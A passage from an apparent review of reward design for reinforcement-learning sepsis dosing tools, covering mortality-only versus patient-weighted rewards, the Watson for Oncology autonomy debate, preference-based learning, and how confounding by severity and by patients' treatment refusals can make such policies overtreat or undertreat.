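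This is mildly reassuring about the risk of picking the wrong weights, but three policies with randomly chosen weights matched clinicians much less often. Agreement on ventilation is also a weak test, because nothing changes in most ten-minute steps.

Cheng and colleagues (2019) kept a separate score for each goal instead of adding the scores together. Their program decided when to order blood tests, which cost money, cause discomfort and can lower a patient's hemoglobin. It rated each decision on the SOFA score, whether treatment followed, how informative the result was, and cost. With several scores, there may be no single best policy. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy does better on one score without doing worse on another. Treatments A and B are both Pareto-optimal, since more patients survive with their independence under A and more patients survive overall under B.

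Someone still has to choose among Pareto-optimal policies, and Riachi and colleagues point out that a weighted sum can miss some of them. Suppose a third treatment has 62 survivors, 48 of them independent. Neither A nor B beats it on both survival and independence. Its score is 0.48 + 0.14w, below the better of A and B at every w from 0 to 1, so a program with a fixed w would never choose it.

Cheng's program ordered a test only if ordering it looked better than not ordering it on every objective, after an allowance for each. The researchers tuned the allowances until the program ordered about as many tests as clinicians did, in effect accepting current practice as the right balance between information and burden. Their evaluation was also unreliable. They estimated that a policy that ordered tests at random 1% of the time gained more information than the clinicians, who ordered more tests.

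Counting a patient's comfort can lead to more treatment. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues (2019) gave their program the highest reward when a patient had no pain and acceptable heart and breathing rates. The program's policy tended to prescribe more morphine than physicians did, according to the 2020 review.

None of these rewards accounts for how patients live after they leave hospital. The studies show that a program can learn from a reward with several parts, but they provide no evidence that such a program would leave fewer survivors disabled.

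### Objections to putting a weight on disability

Defenders of a mortality-only reward can reply that survival and good function usually go together. A dose that keeps blood flowing to the kidneys and brain should both save lives and protect those organs. The value of any treatment in the example can be written as

(1 − w) × (share who survive independently) + w × (share who survive)

If one treatment does better on both survival and independence, it scores higher at every w from 0 to 1, so nobody needs to agree on w. The choice of w matters only when one treatment saves more lives but leaves fewer people independent than the other.

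How often that happens with fluids and vasopressors is unknown, and the indirect evidence is mixed. According to a University of Maryland summary, a 2026 study by Flick and colleagues sorted sepsis survivors into types using three facts available at discharge. The types were strongly associated with both death within three months and disability up to a year later, but ranking them by mortality gave a different order from ranking them by quality of life. In the Australian study, sepsis was associated with many more deaths but hardly any more new disability among survivors. Both studies compare groups of patients, so they can't establish the effects of changing the dose.

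A more practical objection is that hospital records seldom include measurements of how well patients function after discharge. Collecting them is slow, and many patients drop out. In *Longitudinal cognitive recovery after critical illness*, only 84 of 185 eligible survivors completed at least one cognitive test by telephone over a year. If the most impaired people are the hardest to reach, a program trained on the rest would underestimate disability.

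Discharge destination is easier to obtain but a poor substitute. Only 2.9% of the survivors in the German cohort with a recorded destination went straight to a nursing home, although about a quarter were dependent three years later. Insurance records may be more useful. The review *Sepsis-associated encephalopathy* cites a German study of 116,507 survivors in which 31.5% of those previously independent came to need nursing care. A designer could link such records to intensive-care data where the law allows. The data would also need to include each patient's function before admission. Otherwise the program could attribute disabilities that patients already had to the doses, the same kind of confounding that affects estimates of survival.

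The fairness objection is harder to answer with better data. Any w below 1 gives a disabled survivor a lower score than an independent one, and critics can reasonably ask whether such a system would treat disabled people as less worth saving. That depends on the rest of the reward. Suppose a patient was severely disabled before sepsis and will remain so if she survives. If her probability of survival is p, her expected reward is w × p. For any positive w, the dose that maximizes this reward also maximizes p, so the lower score does not change her treatment.

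That protection disappears once the reward also includes a penalty for the burden of treatment. Suppose a more intensive treatment raises survival by 5 percentage points and its penalty is 0.03. For a patient who would recover fully, the gain of 0.05 exceeds the penalty. For a disabled patient, if w is 0.5, the gain is only 0.025, so the program withholds a treatment that it would give to someone else with the same increase in survival.

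A designer can avoid this by scoring the loss of function since admission instead of disability itself. A patient who returns to her earlier condition would then earn the full reward, whatever that condition was. Hodgson and colleagues measured new disability this way, but they had to ask patients three months later how they had been before they fell ill.

Even if the reward function counts only new disability, someone must still decide how large a loss it is. The weights in quality-of-life scores such as EQ-5D usually come from members of the public who imagine a condition, and people who live with a disability often rate their lives more highly than outsiders do. Some critics conclude that the patient should choose w. Setting w to 1 can be defended on the ground that every life saved counts equally, but that is also a value judgment and needs an argument. People who set w at 0.85 and 0.95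 would both choose treatment B, even though they disagree about disability. Someone who sets it at 0.7 would choose A, and hospital records could not prove that person wrong.

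## The case for letting each patient's goals set the reward

If hospital records can't show how much disability or treatment burden should count, the patient has a strong claim to decide, because they will live with the result. On this view, a mortality-only reward is wrong because a designer fixed it in advance for everybody, and a reward that included more outcomes but kept fixed weights would have the same problem. The argument comes from bioethics, where its main example is a system that ranked cancer treatments.

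### The argument from Watson for Oncology

IBM built Watson for Oncology to help doctors choose among cancer treatments. It took a patient's details from the medical record and drew on more than 300 journals, 200 textbooks and training by oncologists at one New York hospital. It then ranked the treatments, showing recommended ones in green, ones to consider in amber and the rest in red. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, objected that the ranking served a single value, which she identified as longer life, and that neither the patient nor the doctor had chosen it.

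One terminally ill patient may want more chemotherapy and another may want palliative care, so no single ranking of treatments suits both. The ranking also looks like a medical finding, so doctor and patient may not notice the value judgment in it. Medicine spent decades moving from "doctor knows best" to shared decision-making, in which the doctor contributes medical knowledge and the patient contributes values. McDougall feared that a hidden, fixed value would bring back paternalism, with a computer instead of a doctor deciding what is best.

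Her description of the hidden value is slightly inaccurate. Watson's ranking used statistics on disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, which a treatment can lengthen without lengthening life. If a critic who studied the system could confuse disease-free survival with length of life, a busy doctor could too.

McDougall thinks the patient's values should determine the order of the options. A defender might reply that doctor and patient can discuss the list once they have it, but she thinks this is too late. She would find a system that made only one recommendation even more worrying. The AI Clinician is such a system, since it names one dose for each state.

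McDougall's remedy is "value-flexible" AI, which can take different values from different users. Designers who deliberately build values into technology, a practice called value-sensitive design, had mostly looked for values that a whole community shares. Her precedent is an urban-planning simulation in which rival groups each stated what mattered to them and judged the alternatives by that standard. She accepts that doctors often fail to share decisions with patients, and she thinks a system that prompted doctors to ask about goals could improve on current practice.

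### Which objections carry over to bedside dosing

Ezio Di Nucci, a bioethics professor, replied in the same journal with three objections. One is that McDougall confuses AI with machine learning. Di Nucci may be right about the terminology, but the distinction matters little for sepsis dosing, because the value judgment is in the reward function, which a person writes before any learning starts. A paper protocol designed only to reduce deaths would contain the same judgment.

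Di Nucci also objects that McDougall overlooks how machine learning could use large datasets to personalize medicine. The AI Clinician does personalize its doses, basing them on 48 variables. But two patients with the same readings get the same dose, even if one wants every possible chance of survival and the other dreads another month on a ventilator. More data could help predict the effects of each dose without revealing which outcome the patient would choose.

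Di Nucci's remaining objection, which is harder to answer, is that advice based on evidence is separate from the decision itself. In the DataEthics interview *Bioethics professor it is about finding the middle ground*, he agreed that Watson should give purely medical advice and leave the patient's values out. This division works if the advice is free of value judgments. A forecast of how many similar patients will survive or need dialysis at a given dose can come close to that, but a ranking can't, because it needs some standard for which treatment goes first. *Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020), his own paper, describes Watson as a system that "ranks cancer therapeutic options". A recommended dose is also the product of a ranking, with only the top option shown. Di Nucci's distinction therefore supports showing clinicians the predicted results of several doses, but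 it does not defend a tool that names only the best one.

Patients with septic shock also have less opportunity to discuss their treatment than cancer patients, who can usually take the list home and think about it. They may be sedated, and the tool recommends a new dose every four hours. If clinicians follow its recommendations, the reward function mostly determines the treatment these patients get.

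McDougall (2019), in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, denied that her argument was "technoapocalyptic" and repeated that medical AI creates both risks and opportunities. Debrabander and Mertes, in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, then distinguished two ways Watson might affect autonomy. How it presents results might affect decisional autonomy, roughly the ability to reach a decision that fits one's own values, while how it produces knowledge might affect practical autonomy, the ability to act on that decision.

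When a patient is unconscious, a relative or doctor decides for her, so the concern about presentation applies to that person instead. The concern about how a system produces knowledge still fully applies. If developers train and test a policy only on survival, nobody learns which doses would serve a patient with other priorities, and her family may know exactly what she would want but have no way to get it.

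Debrabander and Mertes also suggest testing for value-congruence, or how well people's choices match their values. The test comes from research on decision aids, which help patients choose a treatment. Value-congruence would be hard to measure in intensive care. Few people have views on vasopressor doses, so researchers would have to compare patients' outcomes with their goals, and they could interview only the survivors.

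### Solving for every set of priorities at once

A system can take goals as an input without anybody first putting a number on them. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, in *Efficient RL with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Clinical Trial Analysis*, argue that a single policy is too prescriptive when its designers don't know what the user wants. Their example is schizophrenia. Patients want few symptoms and also want to function well in daily life, and they differ over which they would give up. The reward at each step is

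r = (1 − δ)r₀ + δr₁

Here r₀ scores symptoms, r₁ scores functioning, and higher is better for both. The weight δ (delta) runs from 0, for someone who cares only about symptoms, to 1, for someone who cares only about functioning. The standard approach is to find out the patient's δ and then solve for the best policy. Lizotte's team solves for every δ and reports the range over which each treatment is best. They illustrate the idea with four pairs of scores:

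| Treatment | r₀ (symptoms) | r₁ (functioning) | Weighted score | Best when δ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.6δ | below 0.43 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 + 0.1δ | 0.43 to 0.75 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 + 0.5δ | above 0.75 |
| F | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 + 0.1δ | never |

Each weighted score is a straight line in δ, so the best available score is made of straight segments that meet where the recommendation changes. With several decisions in a row, the program works backwards from the last one, as in the Bellman equation, but for each state it carries back a segmented line instead of the single number used in the ordinary method. This works because an average of segmented lines is also a segmented line.

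With data the size of a typical trial (1,290 patients, three treatments and three decisions), the number of corners could in theory have reached 15 million, but Lizotte and colleagues found about 3,000, and the calculation took 6.55 seconds. A sepsis record with 18 steps and 25 possible doses would require a much larger calculation.

The clinician can then explain the result to the patient without mentioning δ. In the schizophrenia example, treatment 9 suits a patient who would give up as many as 7 points of symptom relief to gain one point of functioning. That exchange rate corresponds to a δ of 7/8.

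This method leaves the choice open instead of learning anyone's preferences, which is close to what McDougall asked for. In sepsis, r₀ could be survival and r₁ independence afterwards, so a mortality-only reward is the special case in which δ is 0. But hospital records rarely contain r₁, and Lizotte's team designed the method for randomized trials, which assign treatments by chance. Applied to ordinary records, it would show the exact point at which the recommendation changes, but confounding could make that point wrong.

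### A benchmark on intensive-care records

Treatment F is never the best choice because D beats it on both scores. C, D and E are Pareto-optimal, and the full set of such policies is called the *Pareto frontier*. The goal of multi-objective reinforcement learning is to learn policies all along the frontier, often with a single program that takes the weights as an input.

In *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, Bansal and Sharma (2025) compared three programs of this kind with three single-objective ones on records from MIMIC-IV. The two objectives were survival and a short stay. Two of the multi-objective programs were variants of conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of treatments that clinicians seldom gave. The third was a decision transformer, which uses the type of network used in language models to predict the next treatment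 from the patient's course so far, the chosen weights and the target result. The single-objective programs were an imitation of clinicians, ordinary conservative Q-learning and a double deep Q-network. The reward for these three gave each objective a fixed weight of 0.5.

Bansal and Sharma scored all six programs at 11 settings of the weights, using both weighted importance sampling and fitted Q evaluation. The second method estimates a policy's value from the records with the Bellman equation. The table gives the decision transformer's scores and those of its strongest single-objective rival at high survival weights.

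| Weight on survival | Importance sampling: decision transformer | Importance sampling: conservative Q-learning | Fitted Q: decision transformer | Fitted Q: double deep Q-network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.909 | 0.883 | 0.588 | 0.567 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.883 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| 0.8 | 0.912 | 0.883 | 0.555 | 0.572 |
| 1 | 0.913 | 0.883 | 0.529 | 0.574 |

With importance sampling, the decision transformer had the highest score of the six programs when survival had a weight of 0.6 or more. But its lead over conservative Q-learning was never more than 0.03, and its confidence intervals at those settings were between 0.27 and 0.77 wide. With fitted Q evaluation, the decision transformer led at survival weights from 0.1 to 0.7. The double deep Q-network, which ignored the patient's weights, led from 0.8 upwards, so by that measure a patient who cared mostly about survival would have done better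 with it.

Bansal and Sharma conclude that the decision transformer adapts to preferences, while the single-objective programs are rigid. Their scores don't establish this, because each one adds survival and length of stay together. To show adaptation, they would need to report the two separately and show that estimated survival rises as its weight does. The flat 0.883 for conservative Q-learning is also suspicious, because a fixed policy gets the same total at every weighting only if its survival and length-of-stay scores are identical, which is unlikely.

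The user sets the program's weights, so the program didn't learn anyone's preferences. But the choice of objectives limits which preferences the user can express. Bansal and Sharma describe a long stay as a burden on hospital resources, and they expect the user to be a clinician. Many patients want to get home sooner, but a control that trades survival against bed use could serve the hospital's priorities as easily as the patient's. Bansal and Sharma also give no formula for the length-of-stay reward, so it's unclear whether a death on the second day counts as a short stay.

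### Learning a reward from comparisons

Most people would struggle to give a number for δ but could say which of two outcomes they prefer. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses such judgments. Somebody compares pairs of treatment courses, and the program fits a reward function that gives the preferred course in each pair a higher total. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model. If the two courses have total rewards R₁ and R₂, the model predicts

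probability of preferring course 1 = exp(R₁) ÷ [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and totals of 2 and 1 give 73%. Training adjusts the reward function until these probabilities fit the judgments as well as possible. The program then looks for the policy that maximizes the fitted reward.

In *Treatment Recommendation with Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Kamra and Liu tried this on simulated cancer patients. Two learning programs treated the same patient for six months, choosing one of four doses each month, and a rule compared the results. Under the goal "survive", survival beats death and any other pair is a tie. Under "survive with small tumor", the smaller tumor also wins if the patient survives both courses of treatment. In the main experiment, the second goal counted the drug's toxicity as well as the tumor's final size.

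| Source of the treatment policy | Survival | Final tumor size plus toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant dose | 19.9% | 2.22 |
| Reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death | 27.0% | 1.16 |
| Best weighted sum of the objectives | 29.0% | 0.66 |
| Comparisons: survive | 31.5% | 0.46 |
| Comparisons: survive, with less tumor and toxicity | 31.3% | 0.39 |

The ±1 reward and the "survive" comparisons encode the same goal, so the rise from 27.0% to 31.5% must come from easier learning. One likely reason is that the fitted reward gives feedback every month. The last two rows show that changing the goal had a modest effect. Tumor size plus toxicity fell from 0.46 to 0.39, while survival hardly changed.

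Xu and colleagues also simulated sepsis, and a program decided when to purify the patient's blood. Rewards learned from comparisons led to 7% to 15% fewer procedures than a hand-written reward, and survival was slightly higher.

No patient or clinician judged any of these pairs. Xu and colleagues wrote the rules themselves and present the lack of a human judge as an advantage. The rules always rank survival above death, so they cannot account for a patient who would accept a slightly lower chance of survival in return for much less toxicity.

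Using real judges would not solve this problem if they only ranked outcomes. Someone who prefers independent survival to disabled survival, and disabled survival to death, could have almost any value of w between 0 and 1. To find out how much risk she would accept, researchers would have to ask her to compare chances, such as a 65% chance of survival with a high risk of disability against a 60% chance with a low risk.

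### Preferences taken from discharge summaries

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (April 2026) applies comparisons to real patients, using 25,370 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV. The researchers instructed a language model to act as an expert intensivist and to score each patient's discharge summary:

| Score | Course of the stay |
|---|---|
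| 1 | Sudden or early death that better treatment might have prevented |
| 2 | Death after a long or inevitable decline |
| 3 | Survival with a very poor outcome, or a move to hospice or comfort care |
| 4 | Recovery with significant lasting problems |
| 5 | Good recovery |

The program then learned a reward for each four-hour step from pairs of patients with different scores. It gave more weight to pairs with a wider gap and to summaries that described the sepsis treatment clearly. Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries as a check. Their agreement was 0.910 with the model and 0.917 with one another, where 1 is perfect agreement.

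The learned reward correlated more strongly with recovery than a mortality-only reward did, but slightly less strongly with death. Its rank correlation with days free of organ support in the first week was 0.48, against 0.38 for the mortality-only reward, and its correlation with a score for discharge destination was 0.59, against 0.41.

The researchers assessed each policy by measuring how far clinicians' doses had departed from it. Larger departures from the new policy were associated with higher mortality and fewer days free of organ support. The association with mortality was about as strong as for the mortality-only policy, and the association with days free of organ support was stronger than for any other policy. The results were similar but weaker in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

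This comparison has the same weakness as the AI Clinician's, because patients whose doses are far above a policy's recommendations are usually the sickest. The researchers adjusted for severity at the start, but patients can get worse later. The researchers describe the results as associations and do not claim that the policy improves recovery.

The preferences in this study come from a language model imitating an intensivist, and three clinicians largely agree with them. Patients might rank the outcomes differently. The scale places a sudden death below a slow one, which makes sense for judging treatment, but some people would choose the sudden death. It also gives a patient who chose hospice the same score as one who will need dialysis for life, although the hospice patient may have got what she wanted. Summaries sometimes record such wishes, but the scoring instructions treat them as signs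 of a poor outcome and leave out whether the treatment achieved what the patient hoped for.

The size of the gaps between scores is also a value judgment. The training method treats the step from 2 (death) to 3 (a devastating survival) as equal to the step from 4 (a partial recovery) to 5 (a good one). Clinicians who agree on every score could still disagree about whether those steps are equal.

### When the reward changes after training

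If patients can change the reward, the system must also predict well for goals its designers didn't train it on. *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* (Sharma, Gottesman and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can fail. Some methods learn a simplified model of how patients respond to treatment and tune it to maximize the resulting policy's reward. The tuning makes the model accurate where the reward depends on accuracy, but a simple model can't be right about everything, so it may be badly wrong elsewhere.

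In one of their test problems, an agent can move in two directions. A step covers 1.5 units in the first direction and 5 in the second, but the model can represent only one step length. When the training reward depends only on the first direction, the model learns a step length near 1.5. If the second direction then starts to matter, the model predicts a step of 1.5 units there, but the agent moves 5 and can go over a cliff. A sepsis model tuned to predict deaths might likewise be poor at predicting kidney damage in survivors, and nobody would notice until a patient's goals made kidney function matter.

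Sharma and colleagues also calculated how far such a model's estimates could fall short of the best possible value. For weights other than the training weights, they guarantee only that the shortfall is at most γ × (largest reward) ÷ (1 − γ)². With γ at 0.99 and a largest reward of 1 per step, this limit is 9,900, which makes the guarantee useless because no policy can be worth more than 100.

One solution is to train the model on a range of weights while keeping its performance on the original weights close to the best. In a chemotherapy simulator, this helped most when patients could tolerate few doses. With four to six doses, it reduced tumor diameter by about 35%, compared with 20% for a model tuned to one reward. With more doses, both reduced it by about 50%. But the method needs an accurate simulator during training, and the sepsis systems have only records.

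The AI Clinician avoids this failure because it estimates its transitions by counting, without using the reward. A designer could therefore change the reward and solve the model again in the same way. However, its records have only two end states, death and discharge. Planning for independence would require more end states and data on which patients reached them. It might also require regrouping the patients, since the existing 750 groups could mix people with very different risks of disability.

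### Goals in an emergency

Even a fully flexible system needs someone to specify the patient's goals. When the patient can't speak, a surrogate, usually a relative, has to judge what she would want. Relatives may never have discussed this with her, and they may disagree. The ranges that Lizotte and colleagues calculate would help, because a surrogate need not know the exact weight. Treatment D is best for every δ between 0.5 and 0.7, so a family confident that δ lies in that range need not narrow it further. They need to think harder only if the plausible range includes a point where the recommendation changes.

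A patient's goals may also be unknown when treatment begins. The international guideline recommends fluid within the first three hours but suggests discussing goals within 72 hours. The AI Clinician's training records stop 48 hours after the onset of sepsis, so a similar tool could stop making recommendations before anyone has discussed the patient's goals. It would need a default goal, and choosing one is also a value judgment. Survival is a reasonable default for the first hours because a patient who survives can still refuse further treatment, but that argument weakens as the days pass.

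A patient's wishes may also change during treatment. A patient may want every treatment on Monday and, after three days without improvement, want only comfort. McDougall asked whether a system could adapt to such changes. In a narrow sense it can, because the clinician can enter a new δ. But the system calculated the value of Monday's dose as if every later decision would serve Monday's goals. If that dose was worth its burden only as the start of a long course of treatment, the patient has already borne the burden by the time the clinician changes δ on Thursday.

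The patient's goals should set a dosing tool's reward when the doses under consideration differ in the risk of disability as well as the chance of survival, because choosing a dose then partly decides the goal. Some clinicians will doubt that the tool needs this, since the team and the family decide whether to pursue survival and the tool then calculates how much norepinephrine that takes. This is Di Nucci's division of labor, and it is sensible if the doses differ only in the chance of survival.

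The tool also needs to know about treatment limitations, even when everyone agrees that the goal is survival. Suppose that fluid stabilizes 70% of patients and floods the lungs of the other 30%, while a vasopressor stabilizes 60% and leaves 40% with low blood pressure. Of the stable patients, 90% survive. Of those with flooded lungs, 60% survive with a ventilator and 10% without one. Of those with low pressure, 50% survive either way. The overall survival rates in this invented example are:

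| | Ventilator allowed | Patient has refused a ventilator |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid first | 81% | 66% |
| Vasopressor first | 74% | 74% |

The best first treatment changes because the patient has ruled out a later one. A clinician could enter the refusal as a restriction on future actions, with no need for weights. A tool without this restriction would recommend fluid, and 8 more patients in every 100 would die.

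## Whether mortality-only rewards lead to more aggressive care than patients want

If a system has no record that a patient has refused a ventilator, it can recommend the wrong first treatment for her. A broader worry is that a system rewarded only for survival will recommend too much treatment for everyone. People who call such a system aggressive may mean that it recommends more of a drug than clinicians give, more than helps the patient, or care the patient would refuse. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. For example, if clinicians give too little of a drug, a higher dose may be right. A dose that improves a patient's chance of survival may still be more than she wants.

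### Recommended doses compared with clinicians' doses

The AI Clinician recommended vasopressors more often than clinicians gave them (30% of the time, compared with 17%) but recommended less fluid on average. Among patients who received less vasopressor than it recommended, the median shortfall was 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Komorowski's team suggested that small early doses of vasopressor might spare patients excess fluid. On this reading, the system partly replaces fluid with vasopressors, much as clinicians did in the vasopressor group of the ARISE FLUIDS trial, so "aggressive" describes it poorly.

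Results from other systems are mixed. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a policy that gives about as much fluid as clinicians but starts vasopressors earlier and at larger doses. The policy's advice is hard to interpret because the paper lists norepinephrine both among the drugs that need larger doses and among those that may need smaller ones. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021), Liu, Greenstein and colleagues trained a policy on 21,189 MIMIC-III stays with a reward of +1 for discharge and −1 for death. It recommended the highest vasopressor doses less often than clinicians gave them, but for patients in septic shock it recommended the largest fluid volumes more often.

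These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reward, because the systems also differ in their data, states and learning methods. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues came closer to doing so by retraining their system with an added reward at each step for a fall in the predicted risk of death. The average recommended fluid dose fell from 485 ml to 419 ml per four hours. The policy also recommended vasopressors less often in both sepsis and septic shock, although it chose higher doses slightly more often for patients with sepsis without shock.

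Lu and colleagues found a similar difference in fluid between their process reward and their long-term reward, which also included the final SOFA score, so there is some evidence that distant rewards lead to more fluid than process rewards do. But a process reward can still lead to aggressive treatment. Lu and colleagues' standard policy used one and recommended vasopressors far more often than physicians gave them.

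### A search for doses that make no clinical sense

It is harder to test whether the additional treatment helps, because records don't show what would have happened to a patient on another dose. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) instead looked for advice that clinicians could recognize as wrong. They rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code, using 20,090 admissions from MIMIC-III. They searched for states in which the policy recommended much heavier treatment than usual, and for patients whose predicted outcomes were far better than their real ones. For each selected patient, they used the model to simulate five possible courses under the learned policy and compared these with the patient's medical notes.

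One patient was a woman recovering from heart bypass surgery. Clinicians started fluids and vasopressors about eight hours into her stay, and a few hours later her scans showed signs of fluid on the lungs. By hour 20 they had stopped or greatly reduced both treatments, and her readings were mostly normal. Clinicians most often gave patients in this state 30 ml of fluid over four hours, about enough to keep a drip open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Ji and colleagues judged that following this recommendation would probably have increased her risk of fluid on the lungs. She went home in good condition five days after surgery.

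This recommendation was based on very few patients. The training data contained 632 steps in her state. Clinicians had chosen the recommended dose at only 6 of them, and all six patients survived. They had chosen the usual dose 161 times, and 148 of those patients survived. The rare dose therefore looked better, with 100% survival against 92%. But even if the dose made no difference, six patients in a row would survive about 60% of the time. With three such rare doses, at least one would have a perfect record about 94% of the time. A mortality-only reward makes this kind of luck more likely to mislead the program because it gives only one result per patient.

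The AI Clinician's limit on rare choices doesn't prevent it from recommending more aggressive care than patients want. Komorowski and colleagues presented the limit as a safety feature that restricts the program to decisions clinicians make fairly often. But it removes only choices seen fewer than five times in a given state, no matter how many patients are in that state, so a dose that clinicians chose less than 1% of the time still qualified.

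The policy also recommended rarely used doses in states other than the bypass patient's. Ji and colleagues looked at the 100 states in which clinicians had chosen the policy's recommended dose least often. On average, clinicians had chosen it 1.5% of the time, or about six times per state. These states account for 26.2% of the training steps. In 99 of them, the clinicians' most common choice included no vasopressor. The policy recommended a vasopressor in 87, and in 49 it recommended a dose in the upper half of the nonzero range.

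Part of this imbalance comes from how the researchers chose the states. Where clinicians usually give no vasopressor, a policy can differ on vasopressors only by giving more. But the same applies to much of the system, because patients with sepsis receive no vasopressor most of the time. Random errors in the estimates will therefore tend to add vasopressor treatment, even if a survival reward does not favor it.

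The simulations also had patients leaving intensive care while still on vasopressors, though clinicians normally wean patients off these drugs first. In simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8% of patients were still on a vasopressor at the end, compared with 4.9% in real stays. In one of the bypass patient's simulations, a large dose took at least four hours to raise her blood pressure, although vasopressors act within about half an hour.

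Ji and colleagues traced the early discharges partly to how the code ends a record. The code cuts each record off after 20 four-hour steps, slightly more than the 18 described in the paper, and then adds an immediate transition to survival or death based on the patient's status at day 90. If a patient is still on a high dose at the cut-off and recovers over the following weeks, the data show her going straight from the high dose to survival. The model cannot represent that this transition happens only at the last step, so it overestimates the chance that a stay will end early. The simulations that Komorowski's team reported in 2019 matched the average length of real records, but the rebuilt model produced many more short stays than the real data.

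This study can't show how often the policy overtreats patients. The researchers chose cases because they looked suspicious, described only two patients in detail, and used a rebuilt model rather than the one Komorowski's team selected from 500 candidates. Still, the bypass patient's dose is hard to defend. It was probably caused by a handful of patients who happened to survive, and the same problem could affect any model built in the same way.

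### Evidence of too little treatment

Liu, Greenstein and colleagues conclude the opposite, that programs of this kind are biased against aggressive treatment. They attribute this to confounding by severity. When they defined patient states by ordinary clustering, patients in septic shock received much higher vasopressor doses than other patients in the same state, so clinicians were acting on a difference that the states didn't capture. When the researchers gave more weight to the measurements most closely related to treatment and outcome, doses within each state became more alike, although some mixing remained.

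The rebuilt model of Jeter and colleagues left one patient's low blood pressure untreated, which also points towards undertreatment. This is compatible with the findings of Ji and colleagues, because hidden severity can lower the recommended dose in states that mix mild and severe cases, while small numbers of treated patients can raise it in states where almost nobody gets the drug. The same policy could then overtreat a woman recovering well from surgery and undertreat a man in shock, and a normal-looking average dose would hide both errors. The policies of Lu and colleagues fit this pattern, giving the least sick patients more vasopressor than physicians did and the sickest patients less.

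We can't call either of these an error without knowing the right dose, and for many patients nobody knows it. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, note that randomized trials have not clearly shown which way of escalating treatment is best when norepinephrine is not enough. The best choice may depend on how sick the patient is. Extra treatment is easiest to criticize in patients like the bypass patient, who had no clear need for it.

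### How patients' wishes distort the records

A program can also learn to overtreat because some patients in the records refused treatment. Suppose 1,000 patients are in the same recorded state. Of these, 100 have chosen comfort care, which aims to relieve symptoms rather than prolong life. They get no vasopressor, and 90 die. Clinicians give a vasopressor to half of the other 900, and 30% of patients die in each half.

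| | Vasopressor | No vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort care | No patients | 100 patients, 90 deaths (90%) |
| Full treatment | 450 patients, 135 deaths (30%) | 450 patients, 135 deaths (30%) |
| Everyone in the state | 450 patients, 135 deaths (30%) | 550 patients, 225 deaths (41%) |

The drug has no effect, but the program is given only the bottom row, where the drug seems to prevent more than a quarter of deaths. With rewards of ±100 and no discounting, giving the drug has an estimated value of 40, and withholding it has a value of 18. The program would therefore recommend the drug for all 1,000 patients, including the 100 who have refused it. Even a drug that raised mortality from 30% to 40% would look slightly better than no drug.

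This is confounding by patients' wishes, and here it makes treatment look better than it is, whereas confounding by severity usually makes treatment look worse. Real records can contain both, and the two biases may partly cancel, but nobody can assume they cancel exactly.

The effect is large enough to matter in real research. *Do-not-resuscitate status and observational comparative effectiveness research in patients with septic shock* (Bradford, Lindenauer and colleagues, 2014) covers 24,408 patients in California hospitals. Within a day of admission, 19.6% had a do-not-resuscitate order, which tells staff not to attempt resuscitation if the heart stops. These patients had slightly more failing organs than the others but underwent fewer procedures (an average of 1.0, compared with 1.4). Adding the order to a model that already used 47 other variables, almost as many as the AI Clinician uses,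 improved its predictions of death.

The team then examined activated protein C, a sepsis drug on which observational studies and randomized trials had disagreed. Before the team accounted for do-not-resuscitate orders, patients who received the drug had 22% lower odds of death. After the adjustment, their odds were 15% lower, a difference that chance could explain. Part of the drug's apparent benefit had come from patients' wishes or their doctors' response to them.

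Treatment limitations don't always have this effect. *High Mortality in Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Patients with Do-Not-Resuscitate Orders* covers 712 intensive-care patients in East Asia, 67 of whom had a do-not-resuscitate order on admission. Those 67 were sicker than the others and received vasopressors and related drugs more often, and 90% of them died in intensive care. In a hospital where patients with these orders receive the drug more often, their deaths would make it look harmful. If the 100 patients with the highest mortality in the example all received the vasopressor, the death rates would be 41% with the drug and 30% without it.

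A do-not-resuscitate order is a poor indicator of whether a patient has refused vasopressors. At the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC data, patients with an order on the first day received vasopressors almost as often as matched patients without one (23.8% against 26.4%), but were much less likely to receive a ventilator (31.3% against 44.2%). These orders may therefore have little effect on estimates for vasopressors and a larger effect on a program that advises on ventilation.

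Comfort care is different because it usually rules out the drug, and even a few patients who choose it can change the recommendation. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients in the example had chosen comfort care and 18 of them had died, mortality without the drug would be 32.4%, still high enough to make a useless drug look better than none.

### The AI Clinician's rule for withdrawn treatment

Komorowski's team anticipated part of this problem by excluding patients from whom clinicians had withdrawn treatment. The team identified these patients as those who had received a vasopressor, were off it when data collection ended, and died within 24 hours of that time.

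The rule has a sound purpose, because such records can make it look as if stopping a vasopressor causes death. Excluding them removes one reason the program might recommend continuing the drug.

However, patients who declined vasopressors from the start stay in the data because they never received one. All 100 comfort-care patients in the example would remain. Patients who choose comfort care more than a day after their record ends can also remain. Ji and colleagues described two patients, one of whom was a man with lung cancer and pneumonia. Twelve days after his record ended, he, his family and his clinicians decided against further aggressive treatment, and he died soon afterwards. His death receives a reward of −100, the same as a death that a better dose might have prevented.

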